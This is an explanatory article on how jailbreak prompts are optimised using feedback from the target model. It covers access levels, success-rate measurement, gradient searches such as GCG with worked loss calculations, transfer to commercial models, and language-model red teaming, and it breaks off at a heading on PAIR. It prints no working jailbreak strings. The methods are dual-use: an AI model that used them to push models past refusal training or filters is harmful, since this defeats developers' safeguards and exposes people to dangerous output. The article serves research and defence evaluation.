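# How jailbreak prompts are optimised with feedback from the target model

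## The search loop and what the attacker can see

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its safety training or safeguards should make it refuse. Language models write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. Developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and many add separate filters to the model's input and output. Users found by hand that rewording a request could sometimes undo a refusal, and researchers then automated the search. A program tries a prompt, measures how close the target model (the model under attack) came to complying, and uses the measurement to decide what to try next.

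Wording matters so much because refusal training teaches a model when to refuse, but much less about what makes an answer unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the traditional method as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model should comply fully if the prompt is safe and refuse if it is unsafe. The paper illustrates the weakness with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that had gone through refusal training. Given two versions of a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, o3 fully answered the one in neutral engineering language and refused the blunter one, though both asked for the same quantities.

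Nobody had optimised anything in that example. But if two phrasings of one request can fall on opposite sides of the boundary, an attacker who can test thousands has a fair chance of finding one on the wrong side. No formula gives the best phrasing directly, since the set of possible prompts is enormous and a small edit can change the model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. The attacker therefore has to try candidates and measure the results.

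### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, find the same four steps in most attacks that adapt to their target. In a repeated loop, the attacker proposes one or more candidate prompts, scores each by running it against the target and rating the result, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever generates the candidates to improve the next batch.

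Suppose an attacker has three candidate prompts, A, B and C, which score 1, 4 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. The attacker keeps B and makes three variants of it, which score 3, 4 and 6. The variant that scored 6 becomes the new starting point. The attacker doesn't need to know why B scored higher than A.

Methods differ most in what the update changes. A gradient method updates the prompt itself by computing how a small change to each token would raise or lower a numerical loss, then swapping tokens accordingly. An evolutionary search updates a pool of past candidates by having a language model rewrite some of them. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of an attacker model (a language model that writes candidate prompts) using a reward for each attempt, so what the model learns on one request can carry over to another. People also run the loop. In a competition held by Nasr and colleagues,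 more than 500 participants submitted a text, watched how the system under attack reacted, and edited their best attempt.

The loop's progress depends on the scoring step. If the score records only success or failure, an attacker facing a well-defended model gets a long run of failures and cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In the toy round, A, B and C would all have scored zero, and the attacker would have had no reason to prefer B. Nasr and colleagues say their own evolutionary search would have been little better than random guessing with a yes-or-no score. They also found log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the target assigns to tokens) unhelpful in that search, so they used the target's written output and a grade from a separate critic model as feedback. However, their reinforcement-learning attacks on several other defences did use a score based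 on the probability of a chosen target text. Which signal helps seems to depend on the system under attack.

The loop can also require many evaluations of the target. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 evaluations each for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient method from 2023, which makes 256,000 evaluations for one short string of tokens. These take computing time if the attacker has their own copy of the model. An attacker who has to go through a company's service pays per query and may attract attention.

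### White, grey and black boxes

How finely an attacker can score a candidate depends on what the attacker can observe. Security researchers sort this into levels of access.

| Access | What the attacker has | Signals the search can use |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights and architecture | Gradients and internal activations, as well as token probabilities and text |
| Grey-box | Output scores, but no weights | Token probabilities, as well as text |
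| Black-box | The final output only | Text, refusals, and blocks by a filter |

Gradients are the richest of these signals because they indicate which edits are worth trying before the attacker tries them. Activations, the numbers passed between the model's layers, can reveal a shift inside the model that has not yet changed its answer. Token probabilities can reveal a similar shift at the output. Suppose two candidate prompts both draw a refusal, but the chance of an agreeing first word was one in a thousand for the first prompt and one in a hundred for the second. An attacker who can see the probabilities would keep the second prompt, while one who sees only the text would have no reason to prefer either.

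With black-box access, the attacker has to derive a graded score from plain text, usually with a judge (a model or classifier that scores whether a response is harmful and answers the request). Filters make this harder. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) includes tests against models behind a detector that replaces harmful output with a fixed refusal, so the attacker cannot see how far the model had gone towards complying. By contrast, in an experiment on detectors, Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, which is much more than an outsider would normally get.

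Authors draw the lines between these levels in different places. Nasr and colleagues use black-box "with logits" for what the table lists as grey-box (logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities). Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) call it gray-box in *SoK*, a review of 272 papers on prompt security. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, counts attacks based on logits as white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) extends grey-box to include access to internal activations, and describes many shades of grey. Others, including Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025) in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, use only black-box and white-box. The same attack on token probabilities can therefore appear under any of the three names, so comparing two results requires checking which signals the attacker actually received.

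An attacker's level of access to the target also does not determine which algorithms they can use. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) observes that white-box attacks are often infeasible against proprietary models, whose weights are not public, and treats black-box attacks as the more realistic threat. An attacker can still compute gradients on an open model, use them to optimise a prompt, and then send that prompt to a closed model. If the prompt works there too, researchers call this transfer. For this reason, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defences in a black-box setting, excludes white-box techniques from its threat model but includes the prompts they produce. Hong and colleagues also list methods that approximate a gradient using only repeated queries.

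### The goal in symbols

Let b stand for a harmful request, x for the prompt that the attacker sends, and y for a response. The target model produces y with probability P(y | x), and a judge gives the response a score J(b, y) between 0 and 1. The attacker wants the prompt with the highest expected judge score:

H(x) = Σ P(y | x) · J(b, y), summed over all possible responses y.

*All you need to break LLMs* and *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) both define the goal this way. Geisler and colleagues add that if the judge's score is a well-calibrated probability that the response is harmful, then H(x) is the probability that prompt x draws a harmful response. Calculating H(x) exactly would require summing over every possible response, so the attacker samples a few and averages their scores.

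Many searches optimise a proxy objective, a quantity that is easier to optimise than harmful compliance itself. Mao and colleagues define a jailbreak as the input that maximises the probability of one particular target output. The target is usually a first sentence that agrees to the request. Its probability is easy to compute for an attacker who can see the model's probabilities, and it changes smoothly enough to guide a search. Geisler and colleagues show that this objective is a special case of the general goal, in which the attacker considers only that sentence, gives it the full score and ignores whatever the model writes afterwards.

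### What an attack success rate counts

Papers rarely report the expected score. They report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of test requests for which a judge counts at least one response as a success within a stated number of attempts. It has two settings, the number of attempts n and the score threshold τ above which a response counts. *All you need to break LLMs* writes it as ASR(n, τ). Suppose a judge scores three attempts at each of four requests:

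| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With one attempt and a threshold of 0.8, only request 4 succeeds, so the rate is 25%. With three attempts, request 1 also succeeds, and the rate is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the rate over three attempts to 75%, even though the twelve responses are the same. The 25% is also partly luck, because request 4's high score happened to come first. To correct for this, *All you need to break LLMs* computes the chance that at least one of n responses picked at random from the m recorded is among the k that passed. This chance is 1 − C(m−k, n)/C(m, n), where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from m. With one attempt and a threshold of 0.8, it is one in three for requests 1 and 4 and zero for the other two, so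 the average is about 17%.

A prompt can also have a higher expected score than another but a lower success rate. For example, one prompt might draw a refusal (scored 0) 90% of the time and a complete answer (scored 1) 10% of the time, for an expected score of 0.1. A second prompt that always draws a vague reply scored 0.2 has a higher expected score, but it never passes a threshold of 0.8. The first prompt has an 88% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts.

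In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate counts the goals an attacker reached rather than the attacks that worked. Allowing more attempts per goal therefore raises the rate. They criticise a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG on a Llama 2 chat model. Huang's method had 392 responses per request in which to find one success, while GCG had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap is little evidence of which method is better.

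The same researchers then sent 160 unaltered requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 chat model. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a setting that makes the output very varied, and got at least one successful response for 83% of the requests. In an earlier evaluation with the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model. The two figures are not exactly comparable because the judges differed, and many of the requests were rather mild. Still, the result suggests that some jailbreak methods would struggle to beat plain repetition, so anyone who reports a best-of-many success rate should show that their method does.

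The success rate depends on more than the number of attempts and the threshold. Hong and colleagues treat every result as belonging to a full configuration of target model, attack, defence, set of requests and judge. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, add the model's context to that list. They kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The new system prompt gave the model a personality and had nothing to do with safety. In the most extreme case, the success rate of an attack that used token probabilities rose from 2% to 58% on a Llama 2 model, but on other models the rate fell.

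### Agreement, non-refusal and harm

Papers use words like "success" and "compliance" for three different events: the response begins in an agreeing tone, it contains no refusal, or it gives harmful content that somebody could use.

Suppose a bakery instructs its chatbot to keep its lemon cake recipe secret, and a customer asks for it. The chatbot says it would be delighted to share the recipe, then tells the customer to mix good lemons, butter and flour with care and bake until done. This doesn't reveal the secret recipe, because it gives no quantities or oven temperature. But a program that checks whether the opening sentence sounds agreeable would record a successful jailbreak, and so would one that searches for phrases of refusal and finds none. Both programs would also wrongly record a reply as safe if it opened with an apology, said the chatbot really shouldn't share the recipe, and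 then gave the real one.

Geisler and colleagues report that models frequently begin with the agreeing opening an attack was optimised to produce, then complete the answer harmlessly. In one example, GCG found a string that gave this opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google. The search had nearly succeeded by the measure it was optimising, yet the completed answer was harmless. They conclude that a low success rate under this objective can make a model look far more robust than it is, because the search was optimising for the wrong thing.

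A model can also fail to refuse because it can't understand the request. Some attacks disguise a request so heavily that the model has to decode it before it can answer, and Hong and colleagues found that some models could not. The attacks had low success rates on those models for this reason, and might succeed more often against a more capable model with the same safety training.

Newer safety training makes the absence of a refusal even weaker evidence of a jailbreak, because a response can be safe without being a plain refusal. The safe-completion method that Yuan and colleagues describe, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, rewards the output rather than the decision to refuse. During training, each response receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A complete but clearly dangerous answer has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however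 helpful it is. A safe overview that leaves out the dangerous detail might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give partial, general or redirected answers to many requests that an older model would have refused. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds explanations and constructive alternatives, so a single response can both decline and help.

A search optimises for whatever its score rewards, so an attacker who scores the target's agreement mostly gets agreement. Scoring the harmful content directly requires a judge, and judges make errors. Chouldechova and colleagues use one symbol for the true criterion of success, which an expert applying a written policy might decide, and another for the judge that stands in for it. They also note that few jailbreak studies write the true criterion down.

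### Why defenders run the search themselves

Much of this work comes from people who want models to resist jailbreaks and need to test their defences. The easy way is to run a defence against a collection of known jailbreak prompts, which were effective against some earlier model when they were published. A filter that only memorised 500 of those prompts would cut the attack success rate on that collection to 0%, but it might stop nothing else. Actual defences are better than that, but Nasr and colleagues point out that many of them use known attacks in their design or training, which makes a test on similar attacks too easy. They attacked 12 defences with searches fitted to each one. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them.

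Running one's own search is a harder test of a defence, and a single confirmed harmful answer is enough to show that the defence can fail. If the search finds none, a larger budget or a different score might still have found one, since the score used may have been a poor one, as with the agreeing sentence on Gemma.

How much computing power to assume the attacker has is debatable. Nasr and colleagues assume a lot, as is customary in security research, and argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a GPU cluster is not secure in any strong sense. A company worried about casual misuse could reply that few of its users have a cluster or the patience for such an attack. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this point for detectors, which they think are still worth deploying to block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

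## Gradient search, from text classifiers to chat models, 2017 to 2023

A gradient measures how a model's loss would change if the input changed slightly. An attacker can follow the gradient directly when altering an image, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter. But text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't move a prompt a tenth of the way from "cake" to "bread". Between 2017 and 2023, researchers found several ways to use gradients on text, first against classifiers, which sort texts into categories, and then against chat models.

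### Estimating a swap before making it

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. In one example, changing a single letter in the word "mood" made the classifier move a story about the township of Soweto from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

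To find such letters, they used the fact that the classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one position for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character in the text and a 0 for the others. Replacing character a with character b turns a's 1 into a 0 and b's 0 into a 1. The gradient has an entry for every position, including those of characters that aren't in the text, so the predicted effect of the replacement on the loss is b's entry minus a's entry. One forward pass (running the model on the text) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give this estimate for every possible replacement. Without the gradient, the attacker would need a separate forward pass for each.

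The estimate can be badly wrong because the gradient is the slope at the current text, and the slope may change on the way to the new character. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recomputed the gradient after every change. They also used a beam search, which carries several partly edited texts forward instead of only the best one. With edits limited to 10% of a story's characters, they made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. The edits had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy at the same task fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

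Swapping whole words worked far less well, because a new word often changes the meaning. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review, the classifier ought to change its answer. Once Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to preserve the meaning, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. A jailbreak search mostly avoids this restriction, because the attacker can leave the harmful request unchanged and add tokens next to it, even nonsensical ones.

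### One trigger for every input

HotFlip needed a new search for every text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched instead for one short sequence that would push a model towards a chosen output whatever input it was attached to. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, used it to pick promising tokens for each position, and kept the sequences with the lowest actual loss. The arithmetic is the same as HotFlip's, but this search lowered the loss on the attacker's answer instead of raising it on the correct one. The attacker needs the model's weights only during the search, and anyone who has the sequence can use it afterwards.

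Some of these triggers were a single word. Wallace and colleagues tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding one word before the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on pairs where that sentence did follow from the first. The most damaging words were negative ones, which matched a known bias in the training data, so the search had partly found a shortcut the models had learned. The best triggers lowered accuracy by only 10 to 20 percentage points on pairs that contradicted each other.

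The triggers also affected models not used in the search, though not evenly. Wallace and colleagues optimised triggers to make a question-answering model give a fixed false answer. Their trigger for "why" questions succeeded 32% of the time on the original model and 50% on a second model. Their trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48% of the time on the original model and 4% on the second.

One of the models they attacked was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used about thirty hateful sentences as targets and searched for a trigger that made such sentences more probable. The trigger led GPT-2 to write new racist text after unrelated input, and also worked on a version of the model three times as large. This attack had most of the parts of a later jailbreak search, including a target text and a reusable string of tokens. But GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse, so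 the search had much less to overcome.

The next refinement, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), was designed to study what language models had learned before any further training, not to attack them. It turned questions into fill-in-the-blank exercises and searched for extra tokens that would make the right word more probable. With these tokens, the model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy, against 85% with a prompt written by hand. The tokens were a string of unrelated words that a person would be unlikely to write.

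AutoPrompt works on one position at a time. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for that position, runs the model on each one, and keeps the token that gives the highest actual probability. This testing limits the damage from a bad gradient estimate.

### Replacing tokens with mixtures

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, tried to avoid the jump between tokens. Their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary, such as 60% for "cake" and 40% for "bread". The model then receives an average of the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model), weighted by these probabilities. Ordinary gradient descent works because the probabilities can change gradually, for example from 60% to 61%.

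During the search, GBDA draws random mixtures of tokens from a Gumbel-softmax distribution. A temperature setting controls how close each mixture comes to a single token. Guo and colleagues added penalties for unnatural wording and for drifting from the original meaning, which are easy to include because the mixtures change smoothly. On a news classifier built on the model BERT, the attack reduced accuracy from about 95% to 2.5%.

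But a real model accepts only whole tokens, so the last step is to draw actual tokens from the optimised probabilities. A mixture may fool the model even if no text drawn from it does. Guo and colleagues therefore drew repeatedly until a text fooled the classifier or they reached a limit. This was enough when any wrong category counted as success, but the method turned out to be poor at the harder task of making a chat model write a particular sentence.

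### Robust models or weak attacks

By 2023 several companies offered chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, and existing text attacks mostly failed on them. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini et al., 2023) suggested that either the models were robust or the attacks were too weak to show whether they were.

To decide between these, they built test cases with known solutions. They first tried prompts by brute force until they found some that made a model write a rare piece of text. They then checked whether an attack searching the same set of possible prompts could find one that produced that text. Because at least one such prompt existed, any failure was due to the attack. The existing attacks were too weak, so their poor results on chat models were not evidence that the models were robust.

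### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented an attack that did work, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, a short string of tokens that the search can alter. The parts of the method had appeared in earlier work, and Zou and colleagues credit its success to their combination.

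The search lowers the loss on a target sentence that agrees to the request and restates it. For the bakery chatbot, the target might be "Certainly, here is the secret lemon cake recipe". If x is the whole prompt and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the target, the loss is

L(x) = −log P(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), where the sum runs over the H tokens of the target.

Suppose a target sentence has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.6 in turn. The whole sentence then has a probability of 0.135 and a loss of 2.0, using natural logarithms, and the loss falls as the sentence becomes more probable.

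Zou and colleagues considered other targets. An attacker could target one complete harmful answer, but a model could answer in many other ways, and the suffix would suit only one request. Targeting only the first agreeing word constrains the answer too little, because a suffix could make that word likely by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead. Restating the request in the target keeps the answer on the subject.

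At each step, GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector of every token in the suffix. For each position, it shortlists the tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which are predicted to lower the loss most. It then draws a random batch of single-token swaps from these shortlists, runs the model on each to compute the exact loss, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss for the next step.

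In a toy example of one step, token A occupies a position in the suffix, the current loss is 2.0, and the shortlist contains tokens B and C.

| Token | Gradient entry | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 0.1 | | | 2.0 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The predicted change for B is −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6, and for C it is −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4. A search that relied on the gradient alone would choose B and barely improve. The exact check shows that C is better, and choosing it raises the probability of the target sentence from about 14% to 22%. The gradient was still useful because it picked B and C out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The published GCG algorithm adopts the best swap in the batch even if every swap raises the loss, so the loss can rise for a while before it falls.

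Most of the computing goes into the exact checks, which are the 256,000 evaluations that Nasr and colleagues counted. Checking every possible swap would take far more evaluations. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, for instance, there are about 600,000 swaps per step, or 300 million over 500 steps.

At each step, AutoPrompt chooses one position and tests all its candidate replacements there, while GCG spreads its candidates over the whole suffix. If the chosen position has no good replacement, AutoPrompt makes no progress in that step.

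Zou and colleagues also wanted a single suffix that worked for many requests. They added up the losses over several requests, and sometimes over several models, and looked for swaps that lowered the total. They got better results when they started with one request and added the next only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. This method needs more exact checks, because each candidate must be evaluated for every request on every model.

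### Results on open models

The main tests used two open chat models, Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Meta's Llama 2, which had much stronger safety training. Each had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Zou and colleagues compared GCG with GBDA, AutoPrompt and PEZ, which optimises continuous embeddings and replaces each with the nearest real token. The table gives success rates in per cent.

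| Method | Vicuna: exact harmful text | Vicuna: one request at a time | Llama 2: exact harmful text | Llama 2: one request at a time | Llama 2: shared suffix, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 57 | 56 | 84 |

In the columns for exact harmful text, the model had to write a specified string word for word, while in the others it only had to attempt the request. For the last column, the researchers optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others.

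GBDA had almost destroyed the accuracy of text classifiers, but it achieved almost nothing against the chat models. AutoPrompt did nearly as well as GCG on ordinary requests to Vicuna, so the choice of search hardly mattered on a model with weak defences. GCG did better on Llama 2 and in the tests that required exact text. GCG and AutoPrompt checked the same number of candidates per step, so GCG's advantage came from checking substitutions across all positions in the prompt suffix, where AutoPrompt checked only one position at a time.

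Against Llama 2, suffixes that GCG optimised for a single request worked 56% of the time, while one suffix optimised for many requests worked 84% of the time on requests not used to optimise it. This is odd because the single-request searches could in principle have found the shared suffix too. They must either have got stuck or have lowered the loss without producing compliance, so the lower figure reflects a weakness of the search. Someone who ran only those searches would have thought Llama 2 considerably safer than it was.

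### From an agreeing opening to compliance

GCG's loss covers only the opening sentence of the response, so the attack depends on the model continuing to comply. This is likely because, in a language model's training text, a sentence that announces a recipe is usually followed by a recipe. Once the model has written the opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a "mode" in which it produces the harmful content.

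But the continuation isn't guaranteed, as Geisler and colleagues found with Gemma. The loss can also miss compliance, because a model might start its answer with a heading or go straight to the first step. Zou and colleagues rejected complete harmful answers as targets partly because a model can answer in many ways. That objection also applies to their own target, though less strongly, since an agreeing sentence is only one of many openings. Researchers later tried to fix both problems by scoring the whole response.

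It is hard to say how often an agreeing opening led to real compliance in the early experiments, because of how researchers counted successes. Zou and colleagues define success as a reasonable attempt at the request and note that judging this may take a human. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which appeared two months later, describes a cruder check and attributes it to Zou and colleagues. Under this check, an attack counted as successful if the response contained none of about thirty listed phrases. Most are apologies and refusals, but the list also includes the word "illegal" and the greeting "Hello!".

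Like the phrase search in the bakery example, this check produces both false successes and false failures. It records a failure if a model gives full harmful instructions but adds that they are illegal. False successes matter more for GCG, because the search pushes the model towards the openings that the check counts as successes.

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) later replicated the GCG tests on 100 requests from Zou and colleagues' benchmark, with GPT-4 grading the responses. GCG succeeded on 91% of the requests with a version of Vicuna and 40% with Llama 2, compared with 99% and 56% in the original tests. The studies differ in more than the judge, so the stricter grading may not explain the whole gap. Still, the success rate on Vicuna remained high, which suggests that the agreeing opening was a decent proxy on that model.

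In the replication, GCG also did badly on a model the original paper had not covered, an early chat model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The attack succeeded only 11% of the time, even with full access to the weights. That rate alone doesn't show whether the model resisted the attack or the search failed, the same ambiguity Carlini and colleagues had faced in 2023.

### Transfer to other models

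The most widely noticed claim about GCG was about models whose weights the attackers didn't have. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and a similar open model called Guanaco, then tested them on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table again gives success rates in per cent.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
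| Best short suffix | 47.4 | 34.5 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

These were striking numbers for strings that nobody had optimised on the models being tested. But they varied more between models than the word "universal" in the paper's title suggests. The attacks almost always failed on Claude 2, then Anthropic's latest model. The highest figures also count a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked. For PaLM 2, a Google model, the researchers checked eight responses to each prompt, so an attack on one request could have up to 32 chances. The paper reports its headline result for GPT-4 inconsistently, as 53.6% in its overview and 46.9% in its table.

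Extra attempts can't fully explain the attack's success, because a single suffix raised the rate on GPT-3.5 from 2% to 47%, and requests without a suffix never succeeded on PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, the suffixes exploited something Vicuna and ChatGPT had in common, which a model trained on different data might not share.

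In their measurements, the loss on the open models kept falling as the search ran, but the success rate on the commercial models rose only for the first half of the run and then declined. The later steps fitted the suffix to peculiarities of the open models, so an attacker who used only the loss to decide when to stop would have run the search too long.

In one exercise in the paper, a researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. The suffix was still attached, so this doesn't show that rewording alone would have been enough. But because the near-perfect final result came from a person and an algorithm together, it is harder to tell how much the suffix contributed.

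Eddoubi and colleagues found transfer between open models to be less reliable. They optimised tokens on each of five models and tested them on the other four, counting a success if the tokens worked either before or after the request. Tokens from other models succeeded 52% to 73% of the time on Vicuna, 31% to 59% on a Mistral model, and 12% to 28% on the DeepSeek model. On Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, no other model's tokens succeeded more than 5% of the time. Because they optimised on one model at a time, whereas Zou and colleagues had combined several, their tokens could be expected to transfer less well. Even so, the differences between targets are too large to support a general claim that GCG suffixes transfer.

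The Vicuna figures also raise doubt about whether GCG's optimisation caused the transfer. Suffixes from other models worked only 15% to 25% of the time at the end of the prompt, where GCG had optimised them to go. Most of their successes came after the researchers moved them to the front. Tokens that GCG had optimised for the front worked there 48% to 54% of the time, whichever model they came from. Such similar rates suggest that Vicuna may react to almost any strange text before a request. A trial with random tokens at the front would show how much the optimisation contributed.

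### The family in 2026

GCG has since become the standard starting point for white-box attacks. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write attack algorithms, counts more than 30 descendants of GCG and uses 33 existing methods as baselines. It sorts them into methods that swap individual tokens, as GCG does, methods that optimise mixtures or embeddings, and methods that search without gradients. The term "descendants" is loose, because the list includes GBDA, which predates GCG by two years.

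One of the study's targets was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attack had to make it call a harmful message safe. The best older method, an improved version of GCG, succeeded on 47.5% of 40 requests, while algorithms that the agents wrote succeeded on up to 80%. Low loss during development predicted these results poorly. The older method with the lowest loss on the training request, 0.01, succeeded on only 30% of the other requests.

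A second test targeted a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta that was trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The attack had to make the model write one particular word. The best older method, with its settings tuned automatically, succeeded 82% of the time. In both tests, the text in the loss was the exact output the attacker wanted, so a model that produced it had fully complied, rather than only starting its answer with agreement. The results therefore can't be assumed to carry over to jailbreaks that need a long and accurate harmful answer.

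Eddoubi and colleagues varied only the position of the optimised tokens. With full access to the weights, tokens optimised for the front of the prompt had a higher success rate than a suffix on Qwen 2.5 (60% against 45%), but a lower one on the Mistral model (71% against 94%). Testing only suffixes therefore doesn't show how well a model resists tokens placed in front. The comparison also complicates one account of how GCG works. Successful suffixes draw much of the model's attention (the weight it gives to each earlier token as it writes the next), particularly in its later layers, but when successful tokens are in front, most layers still give more attention to the harmful request.

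Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, try to avoid the backward pass by training a simple linear model to predict the gradient from the forward pass's activations. This increased successful attacks per second by 532% for a one-step attack that alters embeddings directly. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but attempts per second rose from about 5 to 60. Users can't enter altered embeddings through a chat window, so the method helps developers who need many quick attacks for testing or training more than it helps outsiders. GCG should gain less, since each of its steps needs one gradient and hundreds of exact loss checks. The predictor also has to be trained on real gradients, separately for each model and kind of prompt.

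Researchers still disagree about whether gradient methods are good enough for safety testing. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) argue that the shortlist is too noisy. The gradient gives a straight-line estimate of a curved function, as in the toy step, and they say the resulting errors make the search fail when the target text is complicated or the model is well defended. They also object that GCG produces gibberish that a simple filter can detect. They had reason to stress GCG's faults because they were presenting a rival method, but the low success rates on the DeepSeek model and the safeguard model are consistent with their claim that the search fails.

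*Claudini* supports a different reading. The agents' attacks still used gradients but performed much better, mostly because the agents recombined parts of existing attacks and tuned their settings. The weakness may therefore lie less in gradients than in the habit of running one published algorithm with its default settings. On either reading, a failed run of standard GCG is poor evidence that a model is safe.

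Researchers still use these attacks to test defences. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, tested their defence against nine kinds of attack on five models. Six of the nine were gradient methods described here: triggers, AutoPrompt, GBDA, PEZ, and the single-request and multi-request versions of GCG. One of the models was the small Llama 2 chat model on which Zou and colleagues had found that GBDA and PEZ almost never succeeded, even with no added defence. Low success rates for those two attacks on that model are therefore very little evidence that the new defence works.

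## Rewriting prompts in plain language with a judge's score, 2022 to 2026

GCG needs a model's weights, and the suffixes it finds are gibberish. Other methods have a language model write prompts in ordinary sentences and use only the target's replies to decide what to try next.

### One language model testing another

An early example is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind, who wanted to find a chatbot's faults before its users did. The chatbot ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the test questions, and a smaller model scored each reply for offensiveness. The researchers looked for offensive replies to ordinary conversation, a broader target than compliance with a forbidden request. They also wanted questions in natural language, because developers learn little from a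 nonsense string about what real users will run into.

Their simplest method used no feedback. Gopher wrote half a million questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. The next method used those results to choose examples for a second round. Each new question came from a prompt containing five earlier questions, and the chance of drawing a question was proportional to e^(10r), where r was the classifier's probability that the reply to it was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was about 55 times as likely to be drawn as one with r = 0.5. This produced more offensive replies without making the questions much less varied.

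Perez and colleagues also updated the question writer's weights with reinforcement learning, an approach that later attackers took much further. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because the model had settled on one kind of question that worked. A developer looking for many different faults may find this version less useful than the one with a 3.7% rate.

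### PAIR

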